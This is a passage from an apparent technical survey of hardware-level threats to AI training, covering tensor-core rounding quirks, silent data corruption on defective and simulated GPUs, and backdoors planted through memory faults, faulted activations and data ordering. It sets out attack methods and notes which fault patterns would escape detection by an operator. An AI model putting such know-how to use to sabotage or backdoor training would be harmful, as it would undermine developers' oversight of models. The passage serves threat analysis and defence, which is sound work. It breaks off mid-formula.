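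There is an ordinary explanation for why this circuit always rounds down, though one might expect the same behavior from an arithmetic trojan. Computers often store negative numbers in two's complement, a format in which dropping a number's last digits rounds it down. Xie and colleagues suggest that rounding down is the natural choice for a circuit built this way. AMD's FP8 instructions on the same chip add a check that turns very small running sums into zero, which Xie and colleagues describe as a patch.

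### Reconstructing the rules from outside

To find the order of additions, Xie and colleagues had the chip sum one huge number, its negative, and many copies of a tiny number. Any tiny number the chip adds to a huge one is lost, but those it adds after the huge pair cancels survive, so the result shows how many were added later. Repeating the test with the huge pair in different positions gives the whole order. To find how the chip rounds, they used other inputs, such as 1 plus a quarter or three quarters of a unit in the last place, and the negatives of these sums.

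MMA-Sim, a program built from such tests, imitates the matrix units of ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. Its output matched that of real chips bit for bit on more than a million random inputs per instruction, except for some codes for invalid results. *Hawkeye* (2026) also reconstructs the arithmetic of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and describes the same sequence of exact multiplication, truncation and grouped addition.

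Khattak and Mikaitis's first models, built only from carefully designed inputs, disagreed with the hardware on 13% to 22.5% of random FP16 tests, depending on the chip. It turned out that the hardware's answer can depend on which numbers were multiplied to get a product, even when the product is the same. On the V100, adding two terms of 2⁻²³ to 2.25 gives the right answer if 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but the chip drops both small terms if it came from 1 × 2.25. The chip leaves 1.5 × 1.5 in a form with two digits before the binary point, which keeps one more digit at the other end. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake the difference for a fault.

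Rarer quirks took longer to find. A user reported that the models still disagreed with the hardware on some extremely small numbers. These mismatches occurred in 0.006% of the A100 tests in that range. For the MI300 series, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani had to correct their model four times, once because of a single mismatch in 1.25 million tests. The final version matched the hardware on 10 million inputs in each 16-bit format. They calculated that the chance of a mismatch on another input chosen in the same way is almost certainly below 1.4 in a million.

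Such models could serve as a reference for testing chips, but this result is little evidence about rare inputs chosen by an attacker. A single sum of 16 FP8 products has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### No specification to check against

IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, leaves the details of long sums to the manufacturer, as *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) notes. NVIDIA's programming manual, as quoted in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, specifies at least single precision (FP32) for sums with FP32 output, but not the order of addition or the rounding.

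*FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) compared the precision NVIDIA specifies for FP8 with measurements. NVIDIA specifies a precision between those of FP16 and FP32 for Hopper's main FP8 instruction, and none for the equivalent instructions on the B200 and B300. It specifies at least single precision for Ada chips, but the hardware keeps only 13 fraction bits. A result less precise than NVIDIA specifies is therefore not enough to prove tampering.

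Khattak and Mikaitis found that an H100 has two ways to multiply FP8 matrices. One instruction uses the FP8 circuit, which keeps 13 fraction bits, while another first converts the numbers to FP16 and keeps 25. To verify a result, a buyer would therefore have to know which instruction the software used as well as the chip model.

The reconstructed models fill some of these gaps, but they describe how the tested chips behave, which may differ from what the designers intended. Comparing a chip with a model built from clean chips could expose a trojan in that chip. The comparison would miss skewed rounding that a manufacturer had put into every chip, because the researchers would have copied it into their model as normal behaviour.

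## Training on fifteen defective nodes

The matrix units described so far are inexact by design, whereas defective chips give wrong results. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* was the first detailed study of how real defective chips affect the training of language models. Jeffrey Ma of Harvard and three researchers at Amazon Web Services obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent data corruption. They trained models on these nodes and compared the results with those from healthy nodes. The faults were accidental, but the results suggest how much an operator would notice if someone had tampered with the hardware.

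### Isolating the errors

The provider tests each node on installation and again after customers have used it. The tests put heavy loads on the node's communication links and arithmetic circuits, and include a short training run whose correct output is known. All 15 defective nodes had failed these tests, though some had passed at first and failed only after doing training work. Ma and colleagues also used 15 nodes that had passed.

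Even healthy chips can produce different results if they add numbers in different orders, so the researchers used a compiler that fixes the order of every instruction. The healthy nodes then produced bit-for-bit identical results, and any difference on a defective node had to come from its hardware. This method relies on the healthy nodes being correct, so it would miss a trojan present in every chip.

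Ma and colleagues paired each defective node with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Because an error in one layer spreads to others, they repeatedly overwrote the defective node's numbers with the healthy node's to find where errors arose.

In computation synchronisation, the researchers compared the two nodes' outputs after every submodule and copied the healthy node's output to the defective one. Each transformer layer has an attention submodule and a feed-forward submodule, which processes each token separately. They did the same with gradients in the backward pass. Every submodule therefore started from correct inputs, and any mismatch in its output must have arisen inside it.

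Errors could spread within a training step, but parameter synchronisation kept them from carrying over to the next. The defective node completed the forward and backward passes on its own, and the researchers compared its gradients with those of its healthy partner. After the update, they replaced the defective node's weights with the partner's.

The models followed the design of Meta's Llama 3 8B and trained in BF16 on Wikipedia text. The experiment that compared every submodule used half the layers and small batches, because the comparisons greatly slowed training, and ran for 4,500 steps. The gradient experiment used all 8 billion parameters and ran for 2,500 steps.

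### How wrong the results were

The table shows results for seven of the nodes. The second and third columns cover the output of attention in the forward pass. The third gives the average error among the wrong numbers, as a multiple of the correct value, at the worst point in the run. The last column gives the length of the gradient error as a share of the true gradient's length, at the worst step.

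| Node | Wrong numbers | Average error when wrong | Largest gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 318 times | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1,120 times | 1.0% |
| 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 119 times | 1.7% |
| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 1.0 times | 0.4% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 1.1 times | 3.7% |
| 12 | None | – | 0.2% |
| 3 | None | – | Almost 0 |

Node 11 had the highest mismatch rate, about 3%, and three of the 15 nodes showed no mismatches in this experiment. In node 9's backward pass, the average error reached almost ten trillion times the correct value. A ratio this large can arise when the correct value is close to zero, so the absolute error need not have been large. The error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length on any node.

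The errors came in bursts. Nodes 7 and 14 usually gave correct results, with occasional spikes in mismatches. Nodes 10 and 11 made many errors in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts more load on the system.

Ma and colleagues report the size of the gradient errors but not their direction, so we can't estimate from their figures how much harm a deliberate bias of the same size would do.

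### The same loss with different weights

The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps without correcting anything. The loss on every defective node was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily apart. Node 13 made no errors for the first 450 steps, so its weights matched the healthy ones exactly until then, but they quickly drifted away afterward.

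The loss is a poor way to find such errors. Node 10 corrupted its calculations throughout the earlier experiments, yet its loss curve looked normal. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%. At first the loss differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

The weights drifted at a similar rate on most nodes, although some nodes made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only starts the divergence, and the sharp loss surface then drives it. Altenbernd and colleagues also observed lasting divergence in the weights after injecting intermittent faults.

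The one-weight model illustrates how this could work. With a curvature of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplied the gap between the faulty and the correct weight by 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, so the gap shrank. With a curvature of 25 and the same learning rate, the factor would be 1 − 2.5, or −1.5, so the gap would change sign and grow by half at every step. A gap of 10⁻⁸ would then reach 0.01 in 35 steps, and a gap that started 10,000 times larger would get there in 12, only 23 steps sooner.

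A large network can still improve overall when its loss is this steep in a few directions, although a model with a single weight could not train at all on such a steep loss. The gap between the two models grows more slowly once the curvature changes, but by then they have different gradients and follow different paths.

Drift in the weights is therefore poor evidence of an error's size, and even poorer evidence of intent. One flipped bit and a deliberate bias could produce much the same distance between two models. In Ma and colleagues' setup, any drift proved that the hardware had made an error, because two healthy nodes would have stayed identical. But most training runs are not set up to be repeatable to the last bit, so harmless changes can cause drift in them too.

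Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on five network layouts and got different losses. The layout can change the order in which chips add up their gradients. Changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

A trojan that pushed the weights in a consistent direction would cause a shift hidden by this drift. To detect the shift, an operator might have to train several models on suspect chips and several on trusted ones, then compare the averages of the two groups, which would be far too expensive for a frontier model.

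### Fine-tuning and the failure on node 6

Ma and colleagues tested whether the hardware errors made a model worse by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's accuracy and how often its answers differed from those of the model fine-tuned on a healthy node. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model on a healthy node with a different random seed, which changed the order of the training examples.

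The table gives the results for three of the question sets. It leaves out node 6's result on CosmosQA, a test of common-sense reading comprehension.

| | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, healthy node | 90.8% | 37.2% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy, healthy node with another seed | 89.5% | 38.8% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy, defective nodes | 89.7–90.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 83.4–87.1% |
| Different answers, healthy node with another seed | 6.7% | 56.8% | 18.7% |
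| Different answers, defective nodes | 0–6.2% | 0–42.2% | 0–17.4% |

The hardware errors changed fewer answers than the new seed did. This is reassuring about accidental faults, but variation between seeds is a loose standard for detecting sabotage. On MathQA, an attacker could change more than half of the answers without exceeding that variation. The comparison also relies on a single alternative seed.

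Node 3 fits the view that errors only start the divergence. Its gradient errors in pre-training were almost zero, yet 42% of the MathQA answers from the model fine-tuned on it differed from the healthy model's. But the node may have made larger errors during fine-tuning, since the errors a defect causes depend on the workload.

On CosmosQA, node 6 produced a model with zero accuracy. The loss spiked midway through fine-tuning on nodes 4, 6 and 7, then recovered. On node 6 it spiked again near the end, too late to recover. Guessing would have scored better than zero, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. Node 6's errors had been among the rarer and milder ones in pre-training, and its models for the other two tasks in the table were normal. So even a ruined model doesn't prove that a fault is severe, let alone deliberate.

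### Why the same fault does more harm in some runs

Three of the same researchers later tested how much the damage depends on the training settings. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) used 12 defective nodes and trained for 5,000 steps. They counted a node as clearly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above a healthy node's. One of the settings they varied was β₂, which controls roughly how many past steps Adam uses to estimate the size of a weight's gradients.

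| Setting | Worst final loss compared with healthy node | Nodes clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.17% | 0 |
| Learning rate doubled | +0.32% | 0 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | One node diverged | 5 |
| β₂ raised from 0.95 to 0.99 | +0.27% | 0 |
| β₂ raised from 0.95 to 0.999 | +3.08% | 6 |

Raising the learning rate or β₂ also made training less stable on the healthy node, and the hardware errors made this instability worse. The highest learning rate gave the healthy node its best final loss, so an engineer might well choose a setting that makes a run more vulnerable to hardware errors.

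The early part of a run seems to be the most fragile. When training started from a healthy model saved at step 2,000 and kept the highest learning rate, no node ended more than 0.05% above the healthy loss. But in another test from a saved model, with a lower learning rate and a higher β₂, five nodes were clearly worse even though the healthy run was stable.

Whether a defective node makes errors can also depend on the size of the model, so a test with a small model can miss the defect. Node 10 in this study made no errors with the default model. With a model whose layers were more than twice as wide, the gradients spiked and the node eventually produced NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result). Skipping the affected steps didn't help, and training diverged after 1,500 steps.

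### Limits of the experiments

Each model in these studies trained entirely on one node. This makes the effects of a defect easier to see than in a large run, where averaging over healthy machines dilutes them. But the results don't show how errors would spread among thousands of nodes.

Ma and colleagues' pre-training runs were too short to rule out slower damage. They covered about 2.6 billion tokens, compared with 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 2,000 of the 2,500 steps. The GPT-2 and FlashAttention-3 failures both appeared only after about 6,000 steps or more. A steady bias equal to 1% of the gradient noise would need to accumulate for 10,000 steps to overtake the noise. The nearly identical losses are therefore weak evidence that small errors are harmless in a full run.

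Measuring the errors also made them rarer. Node 14 rarely produced errors when the researchers compared every submodule, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. They attribute the difference to the pauses for comparison, which kept the accelerators less busy. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding detailed monitoring lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs. The mismatch rates above probably understate the rates in normal training. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher chooses where each fault occurs and how often.

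Checksums, a cheaper way to verify matrix multiplications, missed the errors on most of Ma and colleagues' nodes.

### Corruption in commercial training runs

Google's *Gemini* (2023) report estimated that silent data corruption would affect training every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them (1.4%) to silent data corruption, a rate of one every nine days.

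*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives more recent figures for Google's TPUs. When a step produced suspicious measurements, the system immediately repeated it and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 training steps overall.

These figures cover only corruption that interrupted a run or looked suspicious. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations continuously during training at ByteDance. In 35 million GPU-hours they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one every eight days for a run on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss, so an operator who waited for visible failures would have missed the other 15.

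All the incidents came from lasting faults that recurred on the same GPUs. Such faults often develop with age. Zheng and colleagues report that tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases at ByteDance, while 40% emerged after about a year of use. Heidary and Joardar simulated an attack that makes chosen transistors wear out early. The resulting faults could easily be mistaken for these defects.

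## Simulated permanent faults in GPUs

Simulation lets researchers choose where a fault lies and how often it acts, which they can't do on a real defective node, and repeat the run as often as they like. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained 7,664 small language models while software imitated a permanent defect in one GPU. This is the nearest published approximation to training on a circuit that computes wrongly throughout a run. Most of the models were unharmed, but some were worse than they should have been even though nothing had visibly gone wrong during training.

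### From a stuck wire to a training run

Engineers often model a permanent defect as a stuck-at fault, in which one wire always carries a 0 or always a 1. The fault has no effect when the correct value matches the stuck one, so the same defect can corrupt one calculation but not the next. A few such faults can make a trained model much less accurate. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018), faults in four multiply-accumulate units of a simulated TPU, about 0.005% of the total, cut a speech recogniser's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%.

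Simulating every wire of a GPU through a whole training run would take too long, so Tyagi and colleagues first simulated stuck-at faults in the H100's design and recorded which output bits came out wrong. This gave them over 6,000 error patterns, which they then replayed in software while real H100s trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 GPUs, with errors injected on one of them.

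Each run had one defect, which appeared at step 2,571, 5,142 or 7,713. It affected one layer and one of the three matrix multiplications: the forward pass (XW), the gradient passed to earlier layers (GWᵀ) or the gradient for the layer's own weights (XᵀG). GPUs carry out large multiplications in blocks called tiles, and the defect corrupted one tile at a time. Its error rate was the chance that it corrupted anything at a given step, so a defect with a rate of 1 acted at every step and one with a rate of 0.001 acted about once in a thousand.

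The main measure of damage was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A clean run of the smaller model reached 28.54. Tyagi and colleagues counted a result as unchanged if it was within 1% of that, because clean runs varied by about that much. A 1% rise in perplexity adds 0.01 to the loss, which is about 0.3% of the clean run's loss. A trojan could therefore raise a model's loss by nearly as much as NVIDIA's switch to FP4 did, and the result would still count as unchanged.

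### Four outcomes

The outcome of a faulty run depended partly on loss scaling, a standard safeguard. Gradients can be too small for low-precision formats, so training software multiplies the loss by a large factor, the loss scale, and divides the gradients by it before the update. If the loss is infinity or NaN, the software skips the update and halves the loss scale.

In the mildest outcome, which Tyagi and colleagues call spike and recover, the defect occasionally caused a NaN, the software skipped that step, and the loss soon returned to its normal path. When NaNs came too often, the run spiked and degraded. The loss scale collapsed, and the software skipped so many steps that the model stopped learning and the loss climbed.

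The other two outcomes would suit a saboteur better. In silent degradation, the errors stayed finite and the run finished without any NaNs, but the loss settled above the clean level. An operator would notice only by comparing it with a clean run, which nobody has for a frontier model. In gradual drift, the loss curve looked the same as the clean one while the weights moved steadily away from the clean model's, so even comparing the loss curves would not have revealed the fault. Tyagi and colleagues link this drift mostly to faults in the backward pass, which added small errors to each update.

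They also tested some of the larger models, trained in BF16, on two language tasks: filling in a missing word in a passage from a children's book, and identifying what a pronoun refers to. Models that had spiked and recovered or gradually drifted were less accurate than clean ones, although their perplexity was close to normal. This is some evidence that a defect can do damage that doesn't show up in perplexity. The evidence would be stronger if the drops were large and measured against many clean runs, because changing only the random seed moved accuracy by one to three percentage points in Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

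Between 57% and 76% of runs ended with unchanged perplexity across both model sizes and all three number formats. These percentages depend on the mix of error rates that Tyagi and colleagues tested, so they are not estimates of how often a real defect would be harmless.

### Why the format that crashed most ranked as most resilient

The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model.

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
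|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues nevertheless rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and then FP16. They base this ranking on the spread of final perplexities, which leaves out crashed runs because they have none. Nearly all the surviving FP8 runs were within 1% of normal perplexity, while the worst surviving runs were about 400% above normal in BF16 and about 600% in FP16. Ranking the formats by the share of unharmed runs reverses the order.

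Which ranking is more useful depends on which failure worries the operator more. A crash wastes machine time, but the operator knows about it and can go back to a saved copy. A model that finishes with a worse perplexity might go into use. FP8 was best at avoiding this second failure, since none of its runs showed silent degradation or gradual drift.

Tyagi and colleagues' explanation is that FP8 has a narrow range, so an error either hits the format's limit and does no harm or produces a NaN. They explain BF16's crashes the same way, but BF16 has a far wider range than FP16, so its higher crash rate must have another cause. One possible cause is that errors in BF16 can be much larger. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.75 gives 49,152 in FP16 and about 2.6 × 10³⁸ in BF16. Later calculations in FP32 can handle the first number, but the second is so close to FP32's maximum that the next few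 operations will probably overflow.

These results don't mean FP8 is safe against an arithmetic trojan. The FP8 runs crashed or recovered because the simulated errors were often enormous, whereas a skewed rounding circuit makes small errors. NVIDIA's Hopper chips truncate FP8 sums, which introduces errors in nearly every multiplication, but dropping the last digits of a number can't turn it into a NaN.

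### Rate, timing and location

At error rates of 0.01 and below, the final perplexities were statistically the same as in clean runs, and damage appeared only at rates of 0.05 and above. Even defects that acted at every step were often harmless, and the damage depended heavily on which defect a run had. In FP16, the median perplexity of runs with such defects was 28.58, almost exactly normal, but one run in twenty ended above 192.

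Defects that appeared earlier did more damage. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that a model is more sensitive before it reaches a stable region of the loss, though an early defect presumably also affected more training steps. Results from real defective nodes support their explanation. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, starting from a healthy saved model prevented almost all the damage at the highest learning rate, even though training then ran for another 4,000 steps on defective nodes.

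The type of multiplication mattered more than whether the NaN safeguard was on. At comparable error rates, about 60% of runs crashed when the fault was in the forward pass or in the gradient passed to earlier layers. Faults in the weight gradients had little effect. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to momentum, which smooths an occasional bad gradient over several steps, and to averaging across 16 GPUs, which divides one GPU's error by 16.

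Both reasons are weaker for a trojan than for a random defect, because momentum leaves a constant bias unchanged and averaging doesn't dilute an error that every chip shares. Averaging also can't fully explain the difference between locations, since a fault in the forward pass reaches the weights through gradients that the GPUs average too. More likely, the locations differ because errors in XᵀG reach only one layer's weights, while errors elsewhere spread further. NaNs also survive averaging, since averaging fifteen numbers with a NaN gives a NaN.

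### Queries, keys and small gradients

Xia and colleagues compared error locations within a single transformer layer. They found that errors in attention's queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Softmax and the additions that follow it shrink these errors before they reach the output, so the loss hardly changes. But the model still attends to slightly wrong tokens, which affects later updates.

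The pattern was the same when the faults were ten times rarer, were in an earlier layer, or corrupted a fixed 1% of the numbers. It also appeared in a model that rescales its queries and keys, which might have been expected to absorb the errors. The GPT-2 failure that Qiu and Yao investigated built up in the query weights too. Although the two kinds of error are very different, both did lasting damage in the same part of the model while the loss looked normal.

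In the backward pass, the effect of a fault depended on the size of the gradients. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by a power of two, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides it by the same power. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so a random flip is more likely to enlarge them.

For example, a BF16 gradient of one millionth has the exponent code 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536, which turns it into about 0.07. If the software first multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, the gradient's exponent code becomes 01111010. The same flip now divides the gradient by 65,536, so the weight update loses only one contribution. The software divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update, which restores the correct ones to their original values.

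Xia and colleagues tested this on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, corrupting only ten numbers at almost every step for about 800 steps. The final loss rose by 0.017 and 0.023. With the scaling and no other protection, it rose by only 0.0003 and 0.0011. Nearly all the damage had therefore come from a few gradients that the flips had made enormous. (When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, training broke down, and scaling alone could not save it.)

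Real defects also seem to do much of their damage through unusually large gradient values. Pei and colleagues tried capping any gradient value that was far larger than recent ones for the same weight. With the cap that best prevented divergence, no node diverged, and the worst node's final loss was 0.83% higher than on healthy hardware. However, capping did not prevent NaNs on the node that produced them.

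### Faults in single matrix instructions

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults at a lower level, in a GPU's instructions for multiplying small matrices. They flipped one bit of an instruction's input and then restored it, so the error affected only that calculation. They trained on a single GPU, so no averaging across GPUs could dilute the faults.

Flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss, but flips in the fraction bits or the sign made no visible difference over 1,000 steps. This doesn't show that small arithmetic errors are harmless, because the faults acted in one step out of ten on average, in one small part of the chip, and flipping a fraction bit raises some numbers and lowers others. A 1% bias needs about 10,000 steps to overtake the noise even when it acts at every step.

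Nearly all the faults that raised the loss were in the backward pass, where they increased the length of the gradient from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁹. Faults in the forward pass caused brief jumps at most. This disagrees with *LLM-PRISM*, where faults in the forward pass were among the most harmful. The results may differ because Tyagi and colleagues replayed patterns from a whole tile, while Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single input bits.

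The two studies agree more closely about the error rate. Altenbernd and colleagues injected one of the more harmful backward faults at four rates, with ten random seeds for each, and measured the loss after 1,000 steps.

| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

When faults were rare, the model recovered between them. When they occurred at every step, it never had the chance.

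Gradient clipping limited most of the damage, but it also erased the whole gradient when a fault made the gradient's length infinite. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the gradient's length, so an infinite length makes that factor zero. The optimiser then moves the weights on momentum alone. In a large run, one faulty GPU could waste every other GPU's work on that step. Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this because they used only one GPU.

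They then trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with faults that occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. In a third set of runs, the software checked for sudden changes in the size of the updates and repeated any step it flagged.

| Parameters | Clean loss | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
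| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30% to 40% of the run. Repeating steps removed the damage and slowed training by only about 1%. However, Altenbernd and colleagues switched the fault off during each repeat, and a permanent defect would still be present.

### How realistic the faults are

The companion study *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the mix of errors in *LLM-PRISM*, which favoured patterns with a single flipped bit. Its team, which included several of the *LLM-PRISM* researchers, simulated stuck-at faults in a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. They ran 63 small test programs and collected about 600 million wrong values.

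About half of the wrong values were zero, mostly because a fault in the control circuits had prevented the calculation. Only 1% were infinite or NaN. Nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking numbers with some bits flipped, and fewer than 40% of these had just one wrong bit. Fraction bits went wrong more often than exponent bits, whose circuits are simpler. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values than faults in the control circuits.

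If real faults mostly hit fraction bits, experiments that flip bits at random exaggerate the size of a typical error. This is especially true of the experiments by Xia and colleagues, who flipped four random bits in 16-bit numbers with eight exponent bits. Crashes can still be common when only a small share of corrupted numbers become NaNs, because a defect that corrupts hundreds of numbers at once can spoil a training step by turning just one of them into a NaN.

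Defects found in GPUs in the field differ from these simulated faults. Zheng and colleagues replayed the training work that had exposed each of 23 defective GPUs. Some GPUs repeated the error every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays, far below the lowest rate in *LLM-PRISM*. Four of the GPUs had faults in matrix multiplication, but all four multiplied BF16 and FP16 matrices correctly. They made errors in FP32, FP64 and, on two of them, some lower-precision formats. Four GPUs are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that the 16-bit matrix errors in these simulations may not be the most common kind.

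Zheng and colleagues also found that errors depended strongly on the data. One GPU made mistakes only when its inputs fell within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. In *LLM-PRISM*, the defect acted at random times, regardless of the numbers the GPU was processing. This matters for bias because the GPT-2 failure happened only when the rounding errors coincided with a stable pattern in the model's numbers. Random timing makes such a coincidence much less likely.

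### Differences from a trojan

Replaying errors as bit flips may also have removed a bias that the simulated circuit had. Suppose the wire that carries the last fraction bit of a result is stuck at 0. The half of results that should end in 1 then come out one ULP too close to zero, so the average error is half a ULP towards zero, the same bias as truncation. A bit flip turns a 0 into a 1 as readily as a 1 into a 0, so the errors go both ways and mostly cancel. A circuit altered to round wrongly would behave like the stuck wire. None of these studies tested a small error that kept the same direction at every step.

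The faults were also chosen at random. An average over random faults helps an operator estimate the risk from accidental faults, but an attacker has no reason to pick an average one. The FP16 runs that ended with a perplexity above 192 are a better guide to what a chosen fault might do, although the attacker would still have to predict which fault would have that effect before the model was trained.

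Each simulation also put the fault in only one of the 16 GPUs. If all 16 had the same fault, averaging would no longer protect the weight gradients, the one location where Tyagi and colleagues found training robust.

The largest model in any of these simulations had 1.3 billion parameters, and larger models might be affected more or less. In FP16, the larger GPT-2 model ended with a changed perplexity in 13.8% of runs, compared with 11.0% for the smaller one. Altenbernd and colleagues saw no such trend, and their largest model degraded the least. Small models can also fail to trigger a real defect. One of Pei and colleagues' nodes made no errors when the model's layers were 1,024 numbers wide, as they are in the larger GPT-2 model, but made some at twice that width.

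## Backdoors planted by faults, batch order and rounding choices

The faults described so far made models worse, but an attacker may want a model to behave in a particular way. Researchers have planted backdoors by corrupting memory, disabling activation functions, choosing the order of the training data, and choosing how to round the trained weights. None of these attacks used an arithmetic trojan, and most relied on information that an arithmetic circuit does not normally have.

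### Memory faults tied to one label

In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) asked whether hardware faults alone could plant a backdoor when the training data is clean and the victim controls the software. They modelled Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The targets were image classifiers pretrained on one large dataset and being fine-tuned on another.

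The simulated faults hit feature maps, the grids of activations that pass from one layer of an image network to the next, but only for images with one chosen label. Because the same distortion kept appearing with that label, the network learned to treat it as evidence for the label. The attacker then queried the finished model to find a small patch of pixels that had the same effect, and added the patch to other images.

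Across five combinations of network and dataset, images with a patch covering about 1% of the image received the attacker's label 99.98% of the time on average. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.60%, and by 2.8% for the smallest network. On models trained without faults, the same search found patches that worked less than 25% of the time, so the backdoor came from the faults. The attack still worked when the faults hit only one batch in ten.

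This design gets around two obstacles that Cai and colleagues describe. The first is that the weights change at every step, so an attacker can't target particular ones, but their attack didn't depend on any particular weight. The second is that training tends to correct errors, but the distortion helped the network predict the label, so training favored using it over correcting it.

The changes were large, however. Most values in the feature maps lay between −1 and 1, and Cai and colleagues judged that flipping a sign or fraction bit would change them too little. Flipping the top exponent bit would make them so large that training would fail, so they chose a lower exponent bit. Skewed rounding usually changes only the last fraction bit, which in FP32 is a far smaller change than any they thought the network could learn from.

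Rounding errors are a greater concern in FP4, which has only one fraction bit. The number 2.4 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, so rounding it up instead of down makes the result 50% larger. A trojan that acted on FP4 activations could make errors large enough to affect the network, but it would still have to make them for the right examples.

Fine-tuning also helps attackers because they can know the starting weights, which they can't when training starts from random weights. In a later attack, Cai and colleagues used a clean public model to choose which weight bits to flip, then flipped them while the victim fine-tuned that model. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues likewise used brief faults in the weights to plant lasting backdoors. An attacker who knows the weights well enough needs to change very little. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues planted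 a backdoor in a finished model by flipping only one bit.

### Faults in activation functions

An earlier attack, *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021), came closer to wrong arithmetic. It targeted the ReLU, a common activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A simulated fault made chosen ReLUs return zero whatever their input, and it acted only on half of the training images of one digit.

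The network learned to associate zeros from these neurons with that digit. To exploit this, the attacker computes an image that makes the same neurons return zero without any fault. Computing it requires knowing some of the trained weights, which Breier and colleagues assume the attacker can recover by measuring the device as it runs. The images could look like icons with some noise added, so they would be hard to blacklist.

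Breier and colleagues trained 100 small networks this way, varying the target digit and the number of faulty neurons. Accuracy on real digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a clean network. The attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time across their experiments. In a convolutional network, faulting 20% of the ReLUs in one layer made eight of 12 computed images work, and faulting 40% made all 12 work. At 60% or more, no image met all the conditions.

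A successor, *DeepBaR* (2024), also makes the processor skip instructions during training. It reports that accuracy fell by at most 0.8% on average.

A trojan in a multiplier or adder could produce the fault itself, since it could return zero as easily as any other wrong value. But the attacker in *FooBaR* watches the training images and switches the fault on when a particular digit, such as an 8, arrives. Breier and colleagues suggest running each calculation two or three times as a defence, but concede that this requires a great deal of extra computation for deep learning. Repetition would also miss a trojan that made the same error each time.

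### Clean data with the gradients of poisoned data

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for example by adding a trigger to some images and changing their labels. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can get a similar result from clean images with correct labels.

The weight update depends only on the sum of the gradients, and different sets of examples can give nearly the same sum. The attack therefore looks for clean examples that make this difference small:

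‖gradient of the poisoned batch − gradient of the clean batch‖

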